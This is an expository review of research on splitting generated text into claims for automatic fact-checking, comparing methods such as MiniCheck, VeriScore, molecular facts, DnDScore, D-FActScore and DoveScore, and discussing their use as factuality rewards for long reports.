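In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested splitting on datasets in which people had labelled sentences as supported or unsupported by given documents. They split each sentence, usually into two to four claims, and counted it as supported only if every claim was. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported items and on unsupported items, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, to 75.6%. Among seven smaller verifiers, the changes ranged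 from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3, and the best of the team's own models lost 1.4. Because splitting also raised the cost two to four times, they recommended against it until it brought a clear benefit.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, studied when splitting helps. Unlike the MiniCheck test, theirs included retrieval. They searched for evidence on each claim, or on the whole text when they didn't split it, and combined the verifier's scores into one verdict per text. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of their combinations. WiCE contains sentences from Wikipedia, FELM contains short ChatGPT answers, and BingChat contains longer answers from Microsoft's chatbot.

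| Texts and average length | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore claims | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, 34 tokens | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, 34 tokens | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM, 67 tokens | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM, 67 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |
| BingChat, 352 tokens | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| BingChat, 352 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 49.6 |

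On single sentences, splitting as finely as FActScore does helped AlignScore, the weakest verifier, but lowered MiniCheck's score by almost nine points. On the longer texts, VeriScore's larger claims mostly helped a little, while FActScore's smaller ones hurt both verifiers. FActScore's prompt split the average BingChat answer into 58 claims, while VeriScore's produced 23.

Hu, Long and Wang explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k_o to k_d, which makes each judgement easier. But it introduces errors of its own, such as claims that have lost their context, and every additional search can bring back misleading evidence. If E is the combined error from splitting and from all these searches, and e is the error from a single search on the unsplit text, then

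change in accuracy = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e)

Suppose E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. A weak verifier that improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on claims gains 11 points overall, since it scores 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 with splitting and 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 without. A strong verifier that improves from 0.85 to 0.90 loses about 4 points. The team did not measure E or e, so the formula can be used to organize the results but not to predict when splitting will help.

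To test whether complexity matters, they joined sentences from the BingChat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of claims. For single sentences, the verifier's F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 at six claims, then fell to 0.62 at nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, whereas FActScore usually produces four or five claims per sentence.

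A second test is less convincing. The team added the preceding sentences to each WiCE sentence but kept the original labels, which covered only the final sentence. If an added sentence was unsupported, the label for the longer text was wrong. On these longer texts, MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting then helped by up to one point.

More recent models still verify short claims better without splitting them. Liu and colleagues tested five models on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims averaging 21 to 36 tokens, depending on the source, with the evidence supplied. Checking the claim directly beat every splitting method with all five. The gap was smallest with Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 86.22 F1 directly, 85.91 with TriQua, 83.63 with VeriScore and 81.11 with RefChecker. With the other four models, TriQua trailed direct checking by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

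Most of this gap came from TriQua rejecting true claims. A claim counted as supported only if all its parts did, so each additional part gave the verifier another chance to reject it by mistake. If a verifier accepts a true part 97% of the time, for example, it accepts a true claim with five parts only 86% of the time. *DecMetrics* (2025), which trains a model to split claims, also reports a slight drop in accuracy after splitting and attributes it to requiring every part to be supported. Part of TriQua's gap may come from errors in the test. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that TriQua rejected but the official label marked as supported, and found that the two main causes were excessive strictness and flawed claims or labels.

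### Learning the right size for a verifier

If the best unit depends on the verifier, a decomposer could learn that unit from the verifier's responses. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) first measured how verifiers respond to claims of different sizes. They took atomic facts from the FActScore study and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also split some facts further, which produced some trivial statements such as "String exists", about a poetry collection called *The String*. They then measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".

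With retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, at two for an older Llama model and at four for a small T5 model. The T5 peak is hardly meaningful, since that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all claim sizes. Claim size made a large difference for the two Llama models.

Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide, one claim at a time, whether to split the claim in two or leave it alone. A separate language model does the splitting, and neither that model nor the verifier changes during training. The reward for a split is the verifier's average confidence in the new claims minus its confidence in the original. If the verifier gives the original a 60% chance of being true, its confidence in that claim is 0.2. If it gives the two halves 90% and 30%, its confidences are 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6,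 so the reward for splitting is 0.4.

This reward depends on confidence in the verdicts, not on whether they are right. Lu and colleagues chose confidence because newly created claims have no labels, and because confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.88 in their data. For claims with two or four facts, their method raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over existing ways of splitting. On text from Perplexity's search-based system, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12.

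On ChatGPT's text, the network learned to make the verifier more confident without making it more accurate. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, dynamic decomposition was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the four alternatives. This comparison makes the alternatives look better than they are, because most of these claims were false and finer splitting makes rejection more likely. Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy to the limits of the verifier, which handled ChatGPT's more complex and less well-sourced claims poorly.

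Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, use labelled sentences and train the decomposer itself, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model first learns from about 13,700 examples by a much larger Llama model. For each sentence, it finds the verifiable part, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies relationships such as cause or attribution, and only then lists the claims. The team then trains it with GRPO on about 2,300 labelled texts. The reward is the sum of three terms, each between 0 and 1:

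- The format term checks that the output has the right structure.
- The verifier term is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the claims, and y is 1 if the original text is supported and 0 if not.
- The checklist term comes from another language model, which judges whether each claim is verifiable, relevant and explicit, keeps its necessary qualifiers and adds nothing new.

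The checklist is essential because the verifier term alone is higher for larger claims. If the decomposer splits an unsupported sentence into a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false claim with probability 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.42 and the verifier term is 0.82. If it instead splits the true part into three claims, each with probability 0.9, the mean rises to 0.62 and the verifier term falls to 0.62. The extra true claims reduce the false claim's effect on the mean, so the decomposer scores better by leaving the true part whole.

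The experiments fit this explanation. Training on the format and verifier terms alone, without the larger model's examples, reduced the average number of claims from 2.00 to 1.49 on Perplexity's sentences and from 5.05 to 3.40 on FELM answers. The F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on Perplexity's sentences, which resembled the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. The full method averaged 2.36 claims on Perplexity's sentences and 5.22 on FELM, with F1 scores of 73.2 and 67.2. Even with the checklist, it did slightly worse on FELM than the untrained model with the same prompt.

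Across six test settings, Magomere and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 71.75, which is 1.99 points above VeriScore's prompt, 5.84 above dynamic decomposition and 6.24 above FActScore's prompt. Macro-F1 should average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, but some of these figures can't do so. On BingChat, dynamic decomposition supposedly scored 67.60 while recognizing 93.69% of supported answers and only 8.02% of unsupported ones. With those rates, macro-F1 can't exceed about 56. Balanced accuracy is a safer comparison and gives the same order at the top:

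| Decomposer | Balanced accuracy | Claims per text |
|---|---|---|
| Distill and Align | 71.37 | 8.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, same prompt | 70.50 | 8.71 |
| VeriScore prompt | 69.55 | 8.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompt, no training | 68.52 | 7.75 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 64.67 | 1.66 |
| FActScore prompt | 64.31 | 22.92 |

The trained model and VeriScore's prompt produced almost the same number of claims, so the gain of nearly two points probably came from better-written claims, not a better claim size. Using moderate-sized claims made a larger difference, since the largest and smallest claims scored five to seven points lower.

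The decomposer also kept some of its advantage with a different verifier, ClearCheck, although its F1 scores were mostly lower than with the verifier it had trained with. It beat an untrained model in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BingChat, it scored 18.7 against the untrained model's 24.9. Splitting the long answers into more than 30 claims made ClearCheck likely to reject at least some of the claims with high confidence, and so reject the answer.

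*DecomposeRL* (2026) takes a similar approach but splits a claim into questions. It rewards the correctness of the final verdict and the questions' diversity, coverage and necessity. Trained on about 5,000 claims, its 7-billion-parameter model matched systems four times its size across 11 benchmarks. It relies on evidence collected in advance, so these results don't show how well the questions work as search queries.

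### Four positions on the best unit

Min and colleagues' case for the smallest units is strongest when the purpose is to locate errors. Separate verdicts on atomic claims show which detail of a sentence is wrong, which a single verdict on the sentence can't do. Tang, Laban and Durrett acknowledge this advantage even though they advise against splitting. But the experiments give little reason to split as finely as FActScore's prompt does. With stronger verifiers, FActScore's prompt led to less accurate verdicts than VeriScore's in every comparison of the two in the *Decomposition Dilemmas* table, and it needed far more searches.

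A second view is that a claim should keep whatever context determines its truth. VeriScore and TriQua follow this view, as do "molecular facts", which add only the context needed to make a claim unambiguous. It has the best support among the methods that split, although VeriScore and TriQua differ on whether a claim with one wrong detail should get partial credit. That should depend on how important the detail is, which neither method takes into account.

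Others think no fixed claim size can be right because verifiers differ. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for repairing claims after extraction, cites dynamic decomposition as showing that the best granularity depends on the verifier. There is good evidence that verifiers respond differently to claim size, but weaker evidence that learning the size is worthwhile, given how well VeriScore's fixed prompt performed. Adapting to the verifier also complicates training, because if developers replace the verifier halfway through and retrain the decomposer to match, the same report may yield a different number of claims, and rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

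Tang, Laban and Durrett object only to splitting a text more finely than sentences. They check each sentence separately and assume that a single document can confirm all of it. For a research report, this amounts to measuring the share of supported sentences, with the harsh scoring described at the start of this section.

### From short claims to long reports

Most of these experiments combine the verdicts on the parts into a single verdict on the whole, so one mistaken rejection can reverse the result. A reward based on factual precision doesn't need that single verdict, because it averages the verdicts on the parts. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims at random, and a report contains 200 claims that are all true, the chance that all 200 pass is about 0.2%, but the expected precision is still 0.97. Mistaken rejections, the main reason splitting did worse than direct checking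 on ClearFacts, would therefore distort a precision reward much less.

Averaging doesn't remove every error, though. If splitting strips claims of their context, the verifier may reject true claims more often in some reports than in others. Reports with long, heavily qualified sentences would then lose reward because of their style.

The tests also used answers much shorter than a research report. The BingChat answers averaged 352 tokens, or roughly 260 words, and even at that length balanced accuracy stayed between 48% and 57% for every combination of decomposer and verifier, at best slightly better than guessing. Without splitting, the whole answer served as the search query, which is a poor way to find evidence on a dozen different points and unrealistic for a report of several thousand words.

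The need to find evidence is the strongest reason to expect splitting to help more in long reports than in the benchmarks. ClearFacts and the MiniCheck tests supply the evidence in advance, but Tang, Laban and Durrett note that splitting may still be necessary when the evidence has to be retrieved. In the Kelvane Bridge passage, one page might name the designer and another give the cost. A verifier that requires a single page to confirm the whole sentence would reject it even if the false statement about Moe were removed, but separate searches could confirm each remaining fact.

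Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether each claim needs its own evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims with FActScore's method, and had annotators mark the passages in news articles that bore on each claim. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true. Splitting helped significantly only when each claim came with its own passages. When the researchers repeated all the evidence for the rumour after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. The best results also depended on correct human judgements of the individual claims. When a model made those judgements, leaving a doubtful claim undecided did less harm than guessing wrong.

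A factuality reward that searches separately for each claim can come close to the condition where splitting helped, if the searches find the right passages. Attribution rewards often can't, because writers usually attach citations to whole sentences. For example, *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits cited sentences about videos and other media into atomic facts and gives each fact all the citations from its sentence. The verifier then checks each fact in a sentence against the same evidence, much as in the condition where splitting failed to help. Splitting still shows which part of the sentence lacks support, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate.

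## Context lost in splitting and how it is restored

Outside its paragraph, "It cost 4.2 million kroner" no longer shows what "it" refers to. A checker that uses these words as a search query will find nothing about the Kelvane Bridge and will count a true claim as unsupported. The four atomic claims in the first two sentences of the passage then score 2/4 instead of 3/4. The checker can probably still check the claim about the designer, because it contains Ingrid Moe's name.

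Splitting can also hide errors in how claims relate to each other. A biography may combine facts about different people with the same name, or a history may put real events in the wrong order, yet each claim can be true on its own. A misleading report with such errors can still earn full reward, whereas losing names and dates in splitting mostly lowers the reward for accurate reports.

### How much context to add

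SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify all rewrite claims to fill in missing references, a step called decontextualization. Replacing "she" with a name isn't always enough, because people can share a name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson. If a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson wrongly credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships, a page about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm it.

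But each added detail is one more thing the evidence has to confirm. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria for what they call a molecular fact:

- **Decontextuality:** read on its own, the rewritten claim means what the original claim meant in its text.
- **Minimality:** among all the rewrites that preserve this meaning, the best is the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

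"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does well on both. Adding her birth date, 6 May 1957, and her club, Hammarby IF, also identifies her, but few documents about her include her birth date, so fewer could confirm the claim.

The cost of the Kelvane Bridge shows how a claim can have too little context or too much:

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Score for the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| It cost 4.2 million kroner. | Unsupported, because the search finds nothing | 2/4 |
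| The Kelvane Bridge cost 4.2 million kroner. | Supported | 3/4 |
| The Kelvane Bridge, whose designer later ran the city planning office, cost 4.2 million kroner. | Unsupported, because the added detail is false | 2/4 |

If the decomposer added the detail about the planning office to all four claims, the score would be zero.

Gunjal and Durrett produce molecular facts with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first asks the model to identify the claim's main subject and, from its own knowledge, whether several people or things share that name. If so, the model picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, year of birth or location. The second prompt gives the model the original text and asks it to add that detail to the claim. The method assumes that only the main subject is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that it relies on the model's own knowledge,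 which could introduce errors, and that it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity.

Gunjal and Durrett used 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to measure how often rewriting adds too much. They tested SAFE's rewriting prompt and a simpler prompt with fewer limits on additions, but not their own method. They looked for rewritten claims that included a second fact from the same answer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. The rewrite added that the album is a compilation. For each such claim, a language model wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the extra one. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one, the addition had changed the verdict.

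This happened to 3.9% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simple prompt. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged many of the additions necessary. For example, a claim that all taxes are due by April 15 has to specify the United States. That left 1.7% and 9.6% of claims with too much added, or about 3 to 19 claims in a report with 200. Not all of these would fail in practice, because the articles in the experiment deliberately left out the extra fact.

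A second test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. The verifier compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if it relied on the right person's page.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims | True claims that matched no page, as a share of all claims | Average words per claim |
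|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims, no rewriting | 68.7% | 22.4% | 1.8% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 3.9% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 2.8% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 4.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting improved accuracy. The molecular method was the best at rejecting unsupported claims, but it still accepted about three in five of them and rejected only about six more than the simple prompt did. Longer claims were also harder to match to a page. The share of true claims that matched no page more than doubled with the simple prompt and the molecular method, and a reward would penalize an honest writer for each of those claims.

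Accuracy alone therefore doesn't favour molecular facts over the simple prompt. Gunjal and Durrett's stronger argument is that molecular facts contain less unnecessary detail. They reviewed 25 claims from each method and judged 13 of the molecular ones minimal, compared with 6 from SAFE's prompt and 4 from the simple prompt. SAFE's other 19 claims were still ambiguous, while 14 of the simple prompt's claims contained too much detail. The samples are small, so these differences are suggestive at best.

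A writer can also avoid the problem by naming the subject in every sentence. If the decomposer doesn't reliably restore references, training will probably encourage this habit, which makes reports easier to check but tedious to read.

### Whether missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson think it is too subjective to ask annotators whether a claim has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but the original sentence may have been about his views in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If a search found that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, the verifier would reject the claim even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Conversely, a claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but only one court fits the description.

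Under one proposal, missing context counts as a problem only if adding it would change the result of the check. GPT-4o first writes a version of the claim with as much context as possible. Separate searches then collect evidence for the extracted claim and for the fuller version, and the verifier judges each against its own evidence. If the extracted claim passes, the verifier also checks whether the evidence found for it supports the fuller version.

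Metropolitansky and Larson ran this test on claims from the Microsoft Copilot answers they had used to compare extractors. The table shows the percentage of each system's claims that were problem cases when the evidence came from Google.

| Result | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fuller version is supported | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Only the extracted claim is supported | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
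| Both are supported, but the extracted claim's evidence doesn't support the fuller version | 9.2 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Even after rewriting, about 5% of claims failed only because they lacked their full context, and a reward would penalize the writer for these. A slightly larger share passed only because context was missing, which would give the writer unearned credit.

Some of these cases probably have nothing to do with lost context. Two versions of a claim lead to different searches, which can produce different verdicts by chance, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens. The fuller version can also fail because the added context is false. For example, the claim that the Kelvane Bridge cost 4.2 million kroner passes, and it is better than the fuller version, which fails because it mentions Moe's supposed job at the planning office.

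When both versions of a claim pass on different evidence, the verdict may be right for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a checker that receives the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. The checker could confirm it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The reward would be the same, but the evidence would show that the check had failed.

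Overall, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had enough context by this standard, compared with 78.3% of VeriScore's and 78.2% of SAFE's. When the evidence came from Bing, the difference between Claimify and VeriScore was not statistically significant. All three systems rewrite their claims, so the test doesn't show how much worse the results would be without rewriting.

### Keeping the short claim and its context apart

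Adding context partly reverses the splitting. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) illustrates this with a biography sentence that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Two are true, so the score is 2/3. If the model adds context from the sentence to each claim, all three mention the 1930s and the score falls to zero.

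Rewriting the sentence before splitting it causes the opposite problem. The rewritten sentence introduces Tarantino as an American filmmaker, and splitting turns this into a separate, true claim, which raises the sentence's score to 3/4. If the model introduces him again in every sentence, the same easy claim is counted each time. Wanner and colleagues found signs of this when they filtered out repeated claims. The average score fell by almost four points when sentences were rewritten before splitting, more than for any other method.

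Wanner and colleagues address this by keeping both a short and an expanded version of each claim. Their prompt, called DnD for decomposition and decontextualization, has GPT-4o mini list these pairs. The verifier then receives the reference document, with the expanded claim as context, and is asked whether the short claim is true. In the Tarantino example, the context identifies the man, but the verifier should judge only whether he was a director. They call the resulting score DnDScore.

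They tested the options on the FActScore study's biographies, which 12 language models had written. The numbers are average percentages of supported claims.

| How the claims were made | Short claim alone | Expanded claim alone | Short claim with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only, with the original sentence as context | 33.0 | – | 41.5 |
| Split, then expand each claim | 33.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
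| Rewrite the sentence, then split it | 44.6 | – | 61.5 |
| DnD, both in one prompt | 35.9 | 47.7 | 51.6 |

Scores for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%. Scores for answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" ranged from 68.9% to 90.8%.

When Wanner and colleagues replaced DnD's short claims with the expanded ones, about 16% of verdicts changed from false to true and about 3% from true to false. In almost half of the verdicts that became true, the expansion had replaced a pronoun. This supports the view that missing context mainly lowers the scores of honest text, at least when the checker already has the right Wikipedia page.

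Human judgement supports adding context, but it doesn't show that DnDScore is better than simply checking the expanded claim. An annotator reviewed 100 cases from the Reddit answers in which expanding the claim had changed the verdict. The annotator agreed with 16% of the verdicts on the short claims, 77% of those on the expanded claims, and 76% of DnDScore's.

DnDScore may also be too lenient. In the "rewrite, then split" row, the verifier judged the same claims in both columns, and these claims already contained names. Adding the sentence as context still raised the score by 17 points. The increase was especially large for some of the weakest writers, such as StableLM 7B (from 21.4% to 38.9%) and Dolly 12B (from 24.1% to 46.5%). The verifier was a small Llama model, and the prompt introduced the sentence with "Given the following context". A weak verifier could easily mistake the writer's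 own sentence for evidence. If the score were used as a reward, this mistake would give credit for false claims because the report had made them. The human check didn't cover biographies, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was justified.

The choice of method can also change which model ranks higher. Wanner and colleagues describe their ranking of the 12 models as consistent, but some models near the top changed places. With plain splitting, ChatGPT scored 48.2% and Alpaca 65B scored 44.0%. But with rewritten sentences as context, Alpaca 65B scored higher, at 73.1% to ChatGPT's 69.6%.

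In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, GPT-4o judged that the source text entailed only 89.1% of DnD's claims, compared with at least 96.6% for SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify. When the text doesn't entail a claim, a verifier may check the claim accurately but still be judging something that isn't in the report.

### Checking the parts against the whole statement

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, restore context after the parts have received their verdicts. They start with a method in which a language model divides a statement into a fixed set of parts (who, what, when, where, why and how), skips any that don't apply, and copies passages from the evidence that support or contradict each part. The system then combines these results into one verdict. In the repaired version, called SIFT, the model rechecks the evidence against the full statement and changes the verdict if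 the two results conflict.

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 short statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. It also includes a test in which Dey and Collomosse split the statements into atomic claims.

| Model | Whole statement | Rigid parts | Rigid parts, then whole statement | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 | 93.3 |

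Dey and Collomosse tested three models on four datasets. Dividing short statements into rigid parts lowered accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations, and looking at the whole statement again recovered 53.2% of the loss on average. With Gemma2-9B, splitting lowered accuracy by 27.6 points, and the second look recovered 17.6 of them. Even with the second look, splitting was less accurate than checking the whole statement directly in eight of the 12.

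Splitting statements into atomic claims left much less damage to repair. On FEVER, atomic claims did about as well as the whole statement with one model and better with the other. Dey and Collomosse conclude that the fixed categories caused most of the harm, not splitting itself. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against forcing every statement into the same fields than they are evidence that systems like VeriScore need to look at the original sentence again.

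A second look may be more useful for judging whether the evidence is good. Dey and Collomosse also used a separate model to check how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict entailed the full statement. On a dataset of claims with several retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B was 67.4% accurate when it judged statements whole, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this check. With SIFT, its accuracy fell to 53.8%, but 68.1% of its "supported" verdicts passed. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an attribution reward, which is supposed to favor verdicts backed by evidence over those that are correct by luck.

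Some of the remaining errors came from what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork aggregation, in which each document supports one part of a statement but the documents don't describe the same event. Dey and Collomosse added a step that compares the full statement with short passages from the retrieved documents and can overrule the verdict based on fixed thresholds. This step reduced these errors on every dataset, but it couldn't repair cases in which the model had identified the wrong person or property, because the step never received the right passage.

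### True facts about different people

In a long text, a model can mix facts about different entities throughout a whole paragraph. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 13B to write a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure with the same name died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

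Replacing pronouns with names doesn't help here, because both men are named Dick Hanley. The claim would have to say that Dick Hanley *the swimmer* died in 1970. Gunjal and Durrett's method tries to add this kind of detail, producing "molecular" claims. They took their 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's data, and most unsupported statements were still accepted as supported, even in molecular form.

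The same mistake could raise the score of the Kelvane Bridge passage. Suppose another Ingrid Moe once ran a city planning office. A search to check the false claim about the designer's later career might find a page about the other Moe. The claim would then be counted as supported, and the score for the first two sentences would rise from 3/4 to 4/4.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, checks claims in groups. First, it puts all the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person into one group. It then finds the real person whose Wikipedia page supports the most claims in that group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. If there are N groups and S_i is the number of claims in group i that the chosen page supports, then

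D-FActScore = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_N) / T

where T is the total number of claims, as before. If a biography presents six facts about a swimmer and four about a football coach as one life, ordinary factual precision is 10/10. D-FActScore chooses the swimmer's page and gives 6/10, provided that none of the other four facts happens to be true of him. If the text makes clear that it describes two men, there are two groups and the score is 10/10 again.

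To test this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography with citations. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
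| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually separated the people who shared a name, while Llama nearly always wrote as if they were one person. The new score also reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name.

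The same reversal could happen within a training group. A report that combines two people and has 12 of 12 claims supported would beat a careful report about one person with 11 of 12 supported. A reward that includes recall could make this worse, because facts about a second person add supported claims that count toward the target K.

Attribution rewards have the same weakness. Each sentence about Dick Hanley can cite a page that supports it, so checking each citation separately would find nothing wrong. Chiang and Lee didn't observe biographies that mixed up people and still had near-perfect citation scores, but only because the models cited too poorly, with adequate support for between 55% and 73% of their sentences.

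These results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary reports, because Chiang and Lee chose names that were likely to cause it. But research reports combine many sources, and companies, drug trials and laws can also have confusingly similar names.

An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group the claims and ChatGPT to check them, measured only part of the problem. For Llama's biographies, the human scores fell by 16.4 points when annotators took identity into account, but the automatic scores fell by only 8.9. The automatic and human scores for individual biographies had a correlation of 0.75 across all three models, but only 0.51 for ChatGPT's biographies, partly because most of those scores were high and close together.

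The method would be harder to apply to research reports. The paragraphs in the study contained about 21 claims each, and Wikipedia gives each person a separate page. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest following links between a person's professional profile, homepage and publication list, but didn't test this.

### True events in the wrong order

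A report can get every person and date right and still mislead readers through the order of events. Suppose a ferry company at Kelvane went bankrupt in 1930, two years before the bridge opened. A report might say that the bridge opened and the ferry company then went bankrupt, which would lead readers to think the bridge ruined the company. If the decomposer extracts the opening and the bankruptcy as separate claims and drops "then", evidence supports both claims.

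In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a dataset of such texts. They began with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, along with the original texts. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time, presenting the events as if they happened in that order. In the paper's opening example, a man's violence comes before the couple's breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. In the false version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

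The program controlled how thoroughly it shuffled the events. It measured this as the share of pairs in the wrong order, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs for n events. In the easiest set, 80% to 90% of pairs were in the wrong order. In the hardest, only 5% to 15% were, which for ten events is three to six of the 45 pairs.

Zheng and colleagues also paraphrased the true and false summaries with techniques such as flashbacks. A true summary may then describe a later event first, so a checker couldn't succeed just by comparing the order of sentences. Two people reviewed 200 of the false summaries and found that at least 96% at every difficulty level had a changed meaning, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

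The test uses AUC, which measures how often a checker scores a true summary above a false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect checker gets 100%.

| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
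| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model, GPT-4o mini, scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text. A better verifier might improve the whole-text scores considerably, since GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. It wouldn't fix FActScore, however, because the atomic claims contain no information about their order in the text.

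DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to put this information back. It divides claims into descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and events, such as a resignation. A model checks all of them against the source. It then arranges the supported events twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the report gives. The formula is

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

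Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E is the share of events that the source supports, and S_D is the share of descriptions that it supports. S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order, the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while factual precision would be 1.

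DoveScore clearly beats other methods that split the text, but it is only one point better than asking the same model to read the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest set. Splitting therefore has little advantage if the only aim is to catch misleading sequences, but DoveScore also shows which individual facts are wrong.

False causes can be harder to catch than false sequences. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and neither is an event, so DoveScore has no order to check. A decomposer could keep the causal connection as a separate claim or, as TriQua does, in a qualifier, but only if the report states the connection outright. In the ferry example, the reader infers the cause from the order of two sentences, so the decomposer may have nothing to extract.

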